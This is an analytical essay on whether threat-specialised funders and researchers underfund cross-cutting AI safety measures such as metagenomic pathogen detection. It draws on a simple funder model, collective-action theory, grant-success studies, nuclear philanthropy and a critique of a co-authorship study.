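# Why cross-cutting AI safety interventions lack champions among specialized funders and researchers

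## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

In AI safety, a cross-cutting intervention reduces harm under several AI threats. One example is a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, which helps regardless of who or what released the virus. The value of a threat-specific intervention depends mostly on one threat being real. For example, research on detecting deceptive models is very useful if models come to deceive their developers, but of little use otherwise. Cross-cutting work is also called "threat-agnostic" or "robust", and much of it falls under resilience, which is a society's capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source.

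A common complaint is that cross-cutting work gets too little money because the people who fund and study AI risk specialize by threat, so no group takes responsibility for measures that address several threats. This claim could be wrong in two ways. The funding might be adequate, or it might be too low for some other reason.

### Three communities

People who worry about misalignment fear an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend and, in the worst case, permanently escapes human control. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace this community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligent machines as a threat to human survival. Its typical projects are technical, such as aligning a model's objectives, constraining what it can do, and interpreting its internal workings. In a review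 of the field commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens finds that AI companies and philanthropists both spend heavily on such research.

The misuse community worries that terrorists, criminals or governments will use AI to cause harm deliberately. Its work looks more like national security work. Researchers test how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, restrict who can use the riskiest tools, and press companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA. Robert Wiblin (2026), who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, interviewed a member of this community, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group. Wiblin's summary points newcomers to that group, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, RAND, the UK AI Security Institute and the safety teams of AI companies. The AI Security Institute also pays for technical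 safety research of the kind misalignment researchers do, so the two communities overlap somewhat.

The AI ethics community is concerned with fairness, accountability and the social harms AI causes now. Its researchers study bias in data and models, ask who should be legally responsible for automated decisions, and look for remedies in regulation and in giving affected people a say in design. It has its own conferences, such as the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Critics of long-term safety work argue that its focus on speculative catastrophes draws talent and money away from work on harms that marginalised people already suffer. Engineers complain in turn that calls for justice are hard to translate into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller measured the resulting split at major conferences, where over 80% of collaborations stay within one of the two communities.

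Official assessments divide AI risks in a similar way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition leaves them to other bodies, including a United Nations panel.

### One measure, three concerns

Early detection of new pathogens is an example of a cross-cutting intervention. According to Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, a call for research proposals, most surveillance today relies on recognisable symptoms or on tests for molecular features chosen in advance. An engineered virus could evade both. Metagenomic sequencing does not require choosing targets in advance. A laboratory collects sewage or nasal swabs, reads fragments of all the genetic material in the sample,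 whether from viruses, bacteria or fungi, and runs software to find sequences that look engineered or otherwise out of place. A warning is only useful if there is still time to act on it. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* sets out a plan to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three.

Suppose a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus and releases it. Sequencing sewage can detect fragments of the virus, and it would work the same way if the attacker were a misaligned AI. Moulange adds that the same tools help establish who made the pathogen, which may deter an attacker who expects to be identified. *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, which Abbey wrote as a staff member of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, explicitly counts "a rogue AI" among the bad actors that such defences should stop. The system also works if the virus came from a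 bat, which is why public-health people like it.

Genomic surveillance does very little for a job applicant whom a biased screening model has marked down. Someone from AI ethics might even count it as a harm. The Center for Health Security (2026), which favours a national genomic surveillance system, also wants the US government to set rules on privacy and oversight as it grows.

So "cross-cutting" is a matter of degree. Hardened computer networks slow down both criminals using AI tools and AI agents that break into other companies' systems, but again do little about discrimination. Incident reporting covers all three concerns, since a register can record incidents involving both biased hiring tools and runaway agents, but it helps mainly by letting people learn from past incidents.

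Whether a measure counts as cross-cutting also depends on how one classifies threats. Bengio and colleagues tabulate resilience measures by type of harm. They list early detection networks under biological and chemical attacks, and reserve the "cross-cutting" row for measures such as public education, third-party audits, incident response protocols and insurance. Pathogen detection is a specialised measure under that scheme. It becomes cross-cutting only if one classifies threats by cause, according to whether a misaligned system, a malicious user or bad luck started the outbreak.

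A specialized funder is a funder, or a programme within one, whose remit and staff are defined by one threat or hazard. If that hazard is pandemics, the funder can count the full benefit of pathogen detection towards its remit, whatever causes the outbreak. Specialization can therefore leave a project without a champion only if the project's benefits are divided among the remits of different funders.

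### The claim, step by step

Put carefully, the claim has four premises, the last of which is supposed to follow from the others:

1. Funders organise money by threat, and employers organise careers the same way.
2. Each group ranks projects by how much they reduce its own threat.
3. The benefits of cross-cutting work fall on several groups, so each group sees only a part of them.
4. Cross-cutting work therefore receives less than its total value warrants.

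Economists would call this a public-goods problem. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of resilience "are diffuse, which can lead individual stakeholders to underinvest". But this doesn't always happen. A project with widely spread benefits may still be one group's best buy against its own threat alone, in which case that group will fund it and the others will benefit without paying. Groups can also agree to share the cost. Whether a good project goes unfunded depends on the sizes of the benefits and costs, as a small numerical model of funders shows.

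People who make the claim often add a political one, that cross-cutting measures lack a champion and a constituency. A champion is a person or body with money or authority who takes responsibility for getting a measure funded. A constituency is a group that gains enough from the measure, and is organised enough, to press for its funding year after year. One enthusiastic official can get a programme started, but without a constituency it may end when she changes jobs.

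### People who say the work is neglected

The argument for spending more outside the models is at least a couple of years old. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that existing strategies often try to affect which AI systems get built and how they spread. They argued that this becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urged work on reducing the harm from whatever capabilities spread. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay, covers deepfakes, racial bias in hiring and cyberattacks, so the idea was relevant to all three communities from early on.

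*Building global resilience to AI risks*, by the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, makes a version of the claim. It argues that prevention takes a large share of the money and attention, that resilience is "relatively neglected", and that a "threat-agnostic approach" is attractive when nobody knows which threat will materialise. The post also raises money for Founders Pledge's own fund, and its example is a $156,770 grant to a Washington think tank. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, but the post gives no figures for how much funding resilience work already receives.

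In biology the best-known advocate is probably Moulange. He uses the term "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders instead of slowing down all technologies. His complaint is the title of Moulange (2025), *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*. When Wiblin asked him in January 2026 how much of this was happening, he answered, "We're barely starting." As evidence he cited a few recent startups and a new programme at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses in AI safety and biosecurity. Abbey, who works at a large funder, similarly thinks that biosecurity is probably neglected on the margin relative to AI safety, and she knows of few training programmes devoted to it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), makes the case to governments, arguing that accidents, misuse and wider disruption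 all reduce what a country gains from AI.

These people are informed, so their agreement is some evidence that the work lacks something it needs. It is weaker evidence that the cause is funders being divided by threat. When Wiblin suggested that the obstacles were tight government budgets, officials with too little time and a scarcity of suitable experts, Moulange accepted the list and put most weight on the lack of people. All three obstacles could exist even if funders were not divided by threat.

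Wiblin also suggested that people focused on misalignment lose interest in biological defences because they expect a superintelligent system to have so many ways of making a pandemic that no defence would matter. This explanation competes directly with the four premises. Moulange thinks the conclusion is too hasty, because even a very clever system needs DNA, a laboratory and hands to work in it, and barriers can be placed at each of these points. Wiblin adds that AI capabilities may grow gradually, in which case every extra barrier makes an attack less attractive to the system. Moulange concedes that someone who is more than 90% sure of doom, and thinks nothing can control a misaligned AI, may as well ignore biology. A funder with that outlook who turns down a biodefence project does so because it doubts the project would work, and it might well decline even if it counted every benefit to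 everyone.

### What would show underfunding

A measure is underfunded if a funder who counted all its benefits would give it more money than it now receives. This depends on how much harm the next dollar would prevent here compared with the next dollar spent elsewhere, so a small budget isn't enough to show that a measure is underfunded.

Nearly everyone in the field believes their work is short of money. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes efforts to mitigate AI risks as "profoundly underfunded". If so, a theory of divided funders has something to explain only if cross-cutting work is worse off than the rest. Which work looks neglected also depends on how one ranks the problems. Dickens, whose main concern is extinction from misalignment, finds the gap in policy advocacy, which on quick estimates gets less than a tenth as much money as research.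 He finds another gap in work to make advanced AI go well for animals, and argues that additional funding there would be highly valuable because the work gets such a small share now. That inference assumes that returns diminish at roughly the same rate in both fields, which would need to be established first.

A more serious difficulty is that others may be paying for the work. Low spending by AI funders does not show that pathogen detection is neglected if health agencies and defence ministries fund it, and to some extent they do. The Center for Health Security says the United States has "already invested substantially" in genomic surveillance. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, included metagenomic surveillance at ports of entry in its budget request for fiscal year 2027. Pathogen detection also has supporters outside the AI field. Public-health,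 environmental and clinical organisations signed a letter from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) asking Congress for at least $120 million for the CDC's wastewater programme that year. An AI funder could therefore reasonably spend its money elsewhere.

But only part of the health budget should count as funding for the cross-cutting measure. *Mapping America's biosurveillance*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes early-warning efforts as fragmented across government, with many aimed at specific pathogens. Money for tracking a known virus buys little protection against an unknown one. The funding is also less secure than it looks. The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) quotes ASM's Amalia Corby on the past year's "patchwork of funding", without a dedicated budget line. IFP proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a federal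 metagenomic system. SecureBio's plan for faster detection depends on a single philanthropic grant of $17.2 million, and its staff expect that protecting a whole country would take far more. Finding out whether a gap remains would require adding up the funding from every payer, and the answer could differ between pathogen detection and, say, incident reporting.

The other innocent explanation is that the project is worse than its rivals. Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work in an AI context, and helping with many threats doesn't count in a project's favour if it helps only slightly with each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counters that people learn to manage bigger harms by managing today's smaller ones, so waiting for proof means never getting it. That is a fair argument for pilots, but it doesn't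 help a funder decide which large programme to back.

Four questions help test whether a case supports the claim. The first is whether there was a cross-cutting option that someone could have funded, with a team and a price. If there wasn't, the shortage may be one of people or ideas. The second is who declined it, since we learn little about specialists' priorities from a funder that never saw the proposal or had just run out of money. The third is what reasons they gave. "Outside our remit" fits the claim much better than "we doubt it works", though stated reasons aren't always the real ones. The fourth is whether a rival explanation, such as someone else paying for the work, a weak project or a change of leadership, would have produced the same decision.

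The strongest evidence for the claim would be a case where a specialized funder agrees that a project is good value overall but rejects it because most of the benefit lies outside its remit, and no one else funds it. Evidence against the claim would be a specialized funder paying for such a project anyway, or a general funder considering all the benefits and still declining.

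## How divided funders can pass over a project that benefits them all

### Three funders and a shared project

Three hypothetical funders each have 10 units of money. One cares only about misaligned AI, another only about people misusing AI, and the third only about accidents. Each can pay for a threat-specific project that costs 10 and prevents 12 units of the harm its funder cares about. A cross-cutting project, such as a network for detecting new pathogens, is also available. It costs 10 and prevents 6 units of harm from each threat, 18 in all.

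A funder acting alone gets 1.2 units of benefit for each unit it spends on its own project and 0.6 for each unit it spends on the network, so it picks its own project. The others do the same, and their combined 30 units of money prevent 36 units of harm. If 10 of those 30 had gone to the network, they would have prevented 42 units of harm in total.

The obvious remedy is to split the cost. If each funder pays a third, it gets 6 units of benefit for 3.33 units of money, or 1.8 per unit. If smaller grants to the specific projects buy proportionally less benefit, each funder can spend its remaining 6.67 on its own project and get another 8 units of benefit. Each funder then gets 14 in total, instead of the 12 it would get from its own project alone.

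If one funder stays out, the other two pay 5 each and get 6 each, or 1.2 per unit. Their own projects return the same, so they are indifferent between the two. The funder that stayed out gets 18 in total, 12 from its own project and 6 from the network it didn't pay for. If two stay out, the last funder would have to pay the whole cost for a return of 0.6 per unit, so the deal fails.

| Number of funders paying for the network | Cost to each payer | Return per unit spent on the network | Total benefit to each payer | Total benefit to each non-payer |
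|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 12 |
| One | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 18 |
| Two | 5 | 1.2 | 12 | 18 |
| Three | 3.33 | 1.8 | 14 | – |

The funders' three totals add up to 42 whenever anyone builds the network, no matter how many of them pay for it. So the funders agree that it should exist and disagree only about who should pay.

Now suppose the network prevents only 3 units of harm from each threat, or 9 in all. That is less than the 10 it costs, and splitting the bill doesn't help, since each funder would pay 3.33 to get 3. So the funders are right not to fund the network. To an outsider, this looks the same as the case where each funder would gain 6, because in both cases three specialized funders have turned down a cross-cutting measure and left it without a champion. The outsider can distinguish the two cases only by estimating the benefits.

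With these costs, division among funders does damage only if the network is worth between 4 and 12 to each of them. Above 12, it beats a funder's own project, so one funder would happily pay for all of it. Below 4, the network's total benefit is less than 12, and even a funder who counted all of it would do better with a specific project. That rules out a network worth 3.5 to each, although its total benefit of 10.5 exceeds its cost. More generally, suppose there are n funders, a shared project costs c and gives each of them b, and their own projects return r per unit. The funders wrongly pass over the shared project when

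r/n < b/c < r.

Splitting the money among more funders widens this range. With six funders instead of three, a network worth just over 2 to each would deserve funding, but no funder acting alone would come close to choosing it.

### What one big funder would do

If a single funder controlled all the money and cared equally about the three threats, it would compare 18 with 12 and build the network, and it would turn down the network worth 9. The model therefore predicts that concentrated funding should solve the problem. If good cross-cutting work still goes unfunded in a field with one dominant funder, then either something other than divided funding is to blame or the dominant funder doesn't act as a single funder would.

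A funder concerned with all the threats might still pass over the network for at least two reasons. A large foundation usually splits its budget among programmes, each with its own staff and targets, and this can reproduce the original problem within the foundation unless someone above the programmes moves money between them. The funder may also care more about one threat than the others. Suppose it gives a share p of its concern to misalignment and the rest to misuse and accidents. A specific project against misalignment is then worth 12p to it, while the network is worth 6 whatever p is, so the funder prefers the specific project when p exceeds one half. This holds whether p measures how much the funder cares about misalignment or how likely it thinks misalignment is to be the real threat. A foundation with a very broad remit and one dominant worry will therefore spend its money as a specialist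 would, and it may be right to if the worry is well founded.

The example also favors the network by assuming that each specific project helps only its own funder. If each project also prevented 2 units of harm from each of the other threats, its total benefit would be 16, and the network's lead would shrink from 6 to 2. Research on making models refuse dangerous requests probably has such spillovers.

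Another assumption has the opposite effect. The model lets a funder keep buying specific projects at a return of 1.2 per unit forever, whereas real funders pay for their best projects first and then move on to worse ones. Once the misalignment funder has only projects that return less than 0.6 per unit left, the network is its best buy even if nobody else contributes. Growth in a specialist's budget can therefore get cross-cutting work funded without any agreement between funders or change in their priorities. Neglect should be worst where specialists have the least money relative to the good projects available to them.

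### Who pays when everyone benefits

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, is the classic account of why people fail to share such costs. If everyone in a group will enjoy a benefit whether or not they paid for it, each member is tempted to free ride by letting the others pay. Olson argued that large groups usually fail to provide such benefits unless someone compels the members to contribute or offers them a private reward. Small groups do better because each contribution makes a visible difference, and sometimes one member gains so much that it pays for everything. This is also why a few firms in one industry can outlobby millions of consumers.

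Three funders make a very small group. If their staff know each other, they can agree that each will pay if the others do. At least one grant process in AI safety already splits costs among funders. Olson's argument therefore explains failures among thousands of small donors, or among national governments, better than failures among a handful of foundations.

Small groups can still get stuck, and the danger may be greater when the project is better. In the original example, two funders left to share the bill are indifferent between the network and their own projects. They would lose nothing by walking away, so they can believably threaten to do so unless the third joins. If the network is instead worth 7 to each funder, two of them would earn 1.4 per unit by going ahead without the third, who can see that they would. The third gets 19 by staying out and 15 by joining. Each funder would like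 to be the one who stays out, so they may all wait for a long time. If the value is 5.5, the temptation disappears, because two funders would earn only 1.1 per unit and would drop the project. Every funder knows that it must pay or lose the network, and paying leaves it with 13.5 instead of 12.

Bargaining creates another difficulty, because a funder can argue for paying a smaller share by saying that the network is worth only 3 to it. If all three say so, the declared benefits come to 9, and a project that deserved funding looks the same as the one that didn't. An outsider who reads the funders' stated reasons will find that all three "doubt the impact".

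### Beneficiaries who do not lobby

Governments can solve the free-rider problem by taxing everyone, but someone has to persuade them to do it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or on many. A subsidy to one industry benefits a few firms and costs each taxpayer very little, so the firms lobby for it and hardly anyone lobbies against it. When a policy takes from one organised group and gives to another, both lobby. Compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders imposes costs on a few companies, which can organise against it, while the public becomes slightly safer without noticing. Such a measure needs an energetic politician or campaigner to push it through.

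Pathogen detection funded by general taxation spreads both its costs and its benefits over nearly everyone, so few people oppose it, but few will go out of their way to defend it. May and Jochim (2012) argue in *Policy Regime Perspectives* that policies without concentrated benefits don't produce strong advocates and come to depend on broad governing coalitions. Their example is the American tax reform of 1986, which had no group devoted to keeping it intact. They contrast it with the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which a "hidden army" of disability rights advocates helped to pass and then helped to make sure officials carried out.

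In 1991 Peter May described policies "without publics", where few people follow the issue and there is little conflict over it, such as protecting the oceans or preparing for catastrophic disasters. No lobby opposes officials while they design such a policy, but they later struggle to find anyone to object to a budget cut, because voters seldom reward preparation for a disaster that hasn't happened.

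Homeland security in the United States is the most developed case. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress and the president enacted a series of laws against terrorism and other extreme events, and created a Department of Homeland Security to lead the work. The effort was cross-cutting in roughly the sense meant here, since it covered aviation, borders, bioterrorism, computer networks and natural disasters. May and Jochim summarise a study of homeland security that they published with Joshua Sapotichne in 2011. The three read testimony to Congress to see whether agency heads and interest groups had taken up the idea of homeland security. They tracked which agencies took part in which debates, to see whether the new department had focused their attention, and who attended the relevant hearings, to see whether a constituency had formed.

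They found the regime "anemic" on all three counts. Many agencies cared about their own part of the problem but not the whole. Other agencies resisted the new department when it moved into their areas, so it did little to coordinate the work. State and local interests didn't become a strong constituency. Washington had put a shared purpose under one department, but the specialists inside and around it carried on much as before, which is a reason not to take the prediction about concentrated funding too literally.

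But May and Jochim also report that homeland security survived despite its weak constituency, which counts against the simple version of the political claim. They call its durability a puzzle, and suggest that technology contracts, grants to lower levels of government and politicians who gained from keeping the terrorist threat in view all helped to sustain it. In Wilson's terms, a programme with widely spread benefits had acquired some concentrated ones. A contractor who sells scanners, for example, has a good reason to defend the programme every year. The same could happen with pathogen detection, which needs laboratories, sequencing machines and people to run them. The microbiologists asking Congress to fund wastewater testing are an early sign of this.

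Such supporters don't necessarily want the most cross-cutting version of the measure. A laboratory with a contract to test for one virus has little to gain from switching to sequencing everything. May and Jochim describe a related problem among public agencies, which tend to redefine a shared task to fit what they already do. So a broad programme can keep its budget for decades while its parts gradually return to working on specific threats.

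They also describe a deliberate attempt to create a constituency. Protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and communications, is expensive, and most citizens never think about it. The federal government set up planning partnerships in 18 industry sectors, covering hundreds of thousands of organisations, hoping that each sector would develop its own community of people who cared about the problem. But the documents meant to guide the partners used shifting definitions of "critical infrastructure" and gave them little sense of a common direction, which a constituency presumably needs in order to know what to ask for.

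### Work that straddles categories

Even a funder who wants to count every benefit has to rely on reviewers, who usually know one field. Sociologists have argued that evaluators mark down anything that doesn't fit their categories. *The Categorical Imperative* (Zuckerman 1999), the best-known statement of this argument, treats stock-market analysts as critics who specialize by industry, much as film or book reviewers specialize by genre. Using data on American companies from 1985 to 1994, Zuckerman reported that a company's shares traded at a discount when the analysts who followed its industry didn't cover it. A company spread over several industries risks this because the analysts in each may not see it as theirs to cover.

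The evidence for this effect, which would parallel the cross-cutting project without a champion, has not held up well. Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, tried to reproduce the results and failed on two of three sets. Using Zuckerman's own data, they traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original and to differences between sets of analyst data. The results were also not robust when they varied the assumptions and tried a later period. They concluded that these data give companies little reason to seek specialist coverage. The theory may still be true elsewhere, but the 1999 paper does not prove a general penalty.

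Research grants give a better test because they involve reviewers, budgets and rejected applications. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) covers all 18,476 proposals, funded or not, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants chose from 1,238 research fields and stated what percentage of the project belonged to each. The researchers turned these percentages into an index of interdisciplinarity with a formula biologists use to measure species diversity. The index is 0 for a project in a single field and approaches 1 for a project divided evenly among very distant fields. A biologist working with an artist scores higher than a biochemist working with a geneticist.

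More interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding. The fitted curve, with a slope of −0.40 on the log-odds scale, implies a success rate of about 20.5% for a proposal scoring 0 on interdisciplinarity and 14.7% for one scoring 1, at the far end of the scale. That is a substantial drop, a bit more than a quarter, though most of the failures in this scheme would have happened anyway.

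Bromham and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The association remained after they allowed for the year, the main research field, the number of fields chosen and the type of institution. Proposals from nearly all fields did worse when mixed with other fields, whereas those from weak fields should have done better if the cause were strong fields being paired with weak ones. Proposals with more investigators did slightly better, so large teams don't explain the association either.

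The researchers could not observe the quality of the proposals. They allow that panels may have lacked people who could judge every part of a mixed project, or that mixed projects may have been worse on average because applicants had to spend time learning each other's language and ended up with a less focused plan. If quality explains the gap, reviewers were doing their job, and the case resembles the network worth only 3 to each funder.

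At first sight, a study of British grants points the other way. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) analysed 44,419 grants awarded by seven research councils between 2006 and 2018. Each council covers a group of disciplines, such as medicine or engineering. The study compared people who had won money from at least two councils with people who had won it from only one. It matched 709 pairs on their records from 2006 to 2010, using criteria such as institution, number and size of grants, papers and citations, and then followed them from 2011 to 2018. The people funded by several councils later won more grants and larger ones.

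In a separate comparison of 958 pairs, investigators funded by several councils published about as many papers as the investigators they were paired with, but received fewer citations within five years. Sun and colleagues describe them as possible "late bloomers", but a young researcher whose employer counts citations might not get the chance to succeed later.

These findings don't contradict the Australian ones, because Bromham's team measured how often proposals succeed and the British data include no rejected proposals. Sun and colleagues point out that the successful investigators in their study could have had a lower success rate but applied much more often, though they think it more likely that such people become better at attracting money. The comparison also leaves out anyone who sought funding from a second council and never got it. Including them might have made interdisciplinary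 careers look less successful.

Someone whose cross-cutting project falls within two funders' remits can apply to both. If an applicant has a 15% chance at each of two councils, and the decisions are independent, her chance of winning at least one grant is about 28%, which is better than a specialist's 20% chance at a single council. The three-funder model doesn't show this advantage because its funders all use the same rule and all reject the project. Real funders have different tastes, and their budgets change from year to year. A team with a cross-cutting project and enough stamina can keep applying until one accepts, though writing three applications for one grant is extra work that specialists avoid.

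How far this applies to AI risk depends on whether a project combines different research methods or different reasons for funding it. A study of bias and deception in the same language model would combine two research communities' methods, so the Australian result is a fair guide to how a panel might treat it. A pathogen detection network could rely entirely on methods from molecular biology, which a biologist could review, but its funders would have different reasons to pay for it. The reviewer most likely to struggle is the one at an AI foundation, who knows why misaligned systems are dangerous but not whether the sequencing will work.

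Reviewers might also understand a mixed candidate well and still turn her down. In *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative*, Fini, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) studied Italy's 2012 national qualification, which decided who was eligible to become an associate or full professor. Their data cover decisions by 174 panels, one per discipline, on 55,497 CVs. Multidisciplinary candidates did worse, as earlier theory would suggest, but the penalty was largest for those with the best records. If panels had merely been unsure about these candidates' ability, a strong record should have reassured them. Fini and colleagues recount that in Hollywood, by contrast, a mixed profile hurt novice actors much more than veterans, whose skill nobody doubted.

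They explain this as a way of protecting the discipline's boundaries. Unlike a mediocre outsider, a brilliant one who is admitted brings resources and prestige and may change what the discipline is about. Consistent with this explanation, the penalty on strong candidates was larger in small, distinctive disciplines and on panels whose members were very typical of their field.

Fini and colleagues expect border-guarding only where evaluators control entry to a group. A grant usually doesn't admit anyone to a group, so border-guarding is a poor explanation for why a foundation declines to buy sequencing machines. It could apply to hiring, because AI safety is a small field with a strong identity. The people who choose its fellows and programme officers also influence which projects will have a sympathetic reader five years later. Nobody has shown that they penalise generalists. If they do,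 the effect on cross-cutting work would be slow and hard to see in a list of rejected grants.

### Preparing for failure

Besides failing to count some of a broad measure's benefits, specialists may actively dislike it because supporting it can seem like conceding that their main agenda will fail. For example, someone who has spent ten years trying to keep AI systems under control may not welcome a proposal that assumes those systems have escaped.

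Nuclear philanthropy is the clearest comparison. People in that field call everything before the first nuclear explosion "left of boom" and everything after it "right of boom". Arms control, disarmament and diplomacy are mostly left of boom, while efforts to stop a small nuclear war from growing, shelter civilians and feed the survivors are right of boom. Almost all the deaths in a large nuclear war would occur after the first explosion, so one might expect donors to put a fair amount of money into right-of-boom work.

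Nuclear funders put very little into right-of-boom projects. In the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of foundation grants, together with some other funders' records, these projects account for at most about one-thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy, even counting grants whose purpose was unclear. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said he would be surprised if the share were really so high. Much of the right-of-boom money went to research on nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. This research can also serve prevention by giving leaders another reason to fear war. Without it, the share for coping with a nuclear war would be even smaller.

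The arms controllers reasonably worry that shelters and food stores could make a nuclear war look survivable, and that plans for keeping it limited could make it look winnable. Either might make a leader more willing to start one. Acton adds that people on the left don't want to admit that anyone could control a nuclear war, because that would help the case for building smaller weapons. He says people on the right avoid the subject for fear of looking like Dr. Strangelove. The subject is also still associated with Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist whose enthusiasm for civil defence many people linked to the arms race. Some donors regard disarmament as a moral end in itself, so the severity of a war they hope to abolish doesn't much affect their priorities.

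This mechanism differs from the one in the three-funder model. An arms controller who thinks that shelters make war more likely objects because she expects them to harm everyone, not because she overlooks their benefit to others, so offering to share the cost won't change her mind. She could be wrong, since wars can begin by accident and shelters might make an attacker less sure of what his weapons would achieve. In the mid-1960s Steuart Pittman, the American official in charge of civil defence, proposed treating civil defence as a form of arms control, starting with technical exchanges with the Soviet Union.

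Division among funders also does not explain why governments did so little. The historian Edward Geist has written that the American and Soviet governments were both willing to risk the destruction of civilisation but saw comparatively little reason to save it if war came. Each had a single treasury, so it could have counted all the benefits. The philanthropists' neglect may also be partly reasonable, because the military already does some of the work. US Strategic Command, which would direct American nuclear forces, plans for what happens after deterrence fails, although its planners mostly focus on fighting the war.

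One detail does fit the model. Most of the money for clearly right-of-boom projects came from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), general funders that also support global health and farm animal welfare. One of their larger grants, about $3.1 million, went to Penn State University for research on producing food after a nuclear war, an asteroid strike or a supervolcano eruption. This research cuts across hazards, and its funder did not specialize in any one of them.

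The fear that better defences encourage recklessness is plausible in some AI cases and weak in others. A company might cite improved pandemic defences to justify releasing a riskier model, but those defences would hardly embolden a terrorist. Some people worried about misalignment are fatalistic about biodefence, and their attitude has a closer Cold War parallel. Americans used to joke that all they could do on seeing the flash of a nuclear bomb was prepare to die.

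The suspicion can also outlast the people who held it. If analysts assume that foundations won't pay for right-of-boom work, they don't propose any. The foundations then see few good proposals and make few grants, which confirms the analysts' assumption. A programme officer with no objection to the work could go years without seeing a good proposal for it.

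## Co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers

One premise of the claim is that employers organise careers by threat. If they do, researchers should mostly work with people who share their main worry. Author lists on conference papers offer a way to check this, and Roytburg and Miller used them to measure how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together.

### How the study sorted people

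Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialize in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. They compiled 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "loss of control", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing", and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one. A language model then removed papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

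Each paper's score is the number of safety terms it matched divided by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched. Papers with only safety terms score 1, those with only ethics terms score 0, and those with both are "mixed". There are 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. Each author's score is calculated the same way from all their papers combined.

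Roytburg and Miller then built two networks. The author network links people who have written a paper together and includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers. The paper network links papers that have an author in common. The main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two members of the same group. Two equal groups that mixed at random would have a homophily of about 50%.

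In the author network, 83.1% of links were between researchers in the same community, a measure called homophily. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the two communities lowers each community's figure but is counted only once in the total. The paper network was less divided, with a homophily of 71.2%.

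Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% lay on 88.1%. In the abstract they attribute this concentration to 5% of papers, but in the detailed results they rank authors. Homophily rose to 85.8% when they deleted the 100 best-connected authors and to 90.7% when they deleted 400. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of brokers.

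### How deep the division goes

Only 9.5% of the papers are mixed, but 51% of authors with two or more papers are. This is partly because one paper of each kind is enough to make an author mixed. If papers were assigned to authors at random, about 59% of authors with exactly two papers would be mixed, and the share would be higher for those with three or four. The actual share is lower, so researchers do specialize, but about half of those with two or more papers have used the vocabulary of both fields.

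Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side, but it apparently includes people who work on both. They count someone as pure safety only if none of that person's papers matches an ethics term, and as pure ethics only if none matches a safety term. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because it would have to count as both safety and ethics. Homophily among pure authors alone would therefore be 100% by definition. The published percentages are almost exactly consistent with one another if every link joins members of just two groups, so the calculation apparently put each mixed author on the nearer side. A collaboration between two people who both do some of each would then count as evidence of division if both were put on the same side.

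Co-authors also get their labels partly from the same papers. If a researcher has two papers and wrote one of them with a colleague, half of her label comes from a paper that also helps determine the colleague's label. This raises homophily even if people choose co-authors without regard to field. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the link between shared papers and labels, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from that link.

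The paper network avoids this problem because each paper is scored on its own words. In this network, only 46.5% of the links involving a safety paper lead to another safety paper. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a few people who publish in both fields and so link many papers. They may be right, but over half of the safety papers' links lead outside the field, so it is hard to call the field closed.

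The evidence about brokers is weaker still. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the chains in the real network and 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. Deleting 200 top authors cut the real figure to 50.8% and the shuffled one to 47.5%. Almost any co-authorship network depends on its most prolific members, and this one would even if safety and ethics weren't separate categories.

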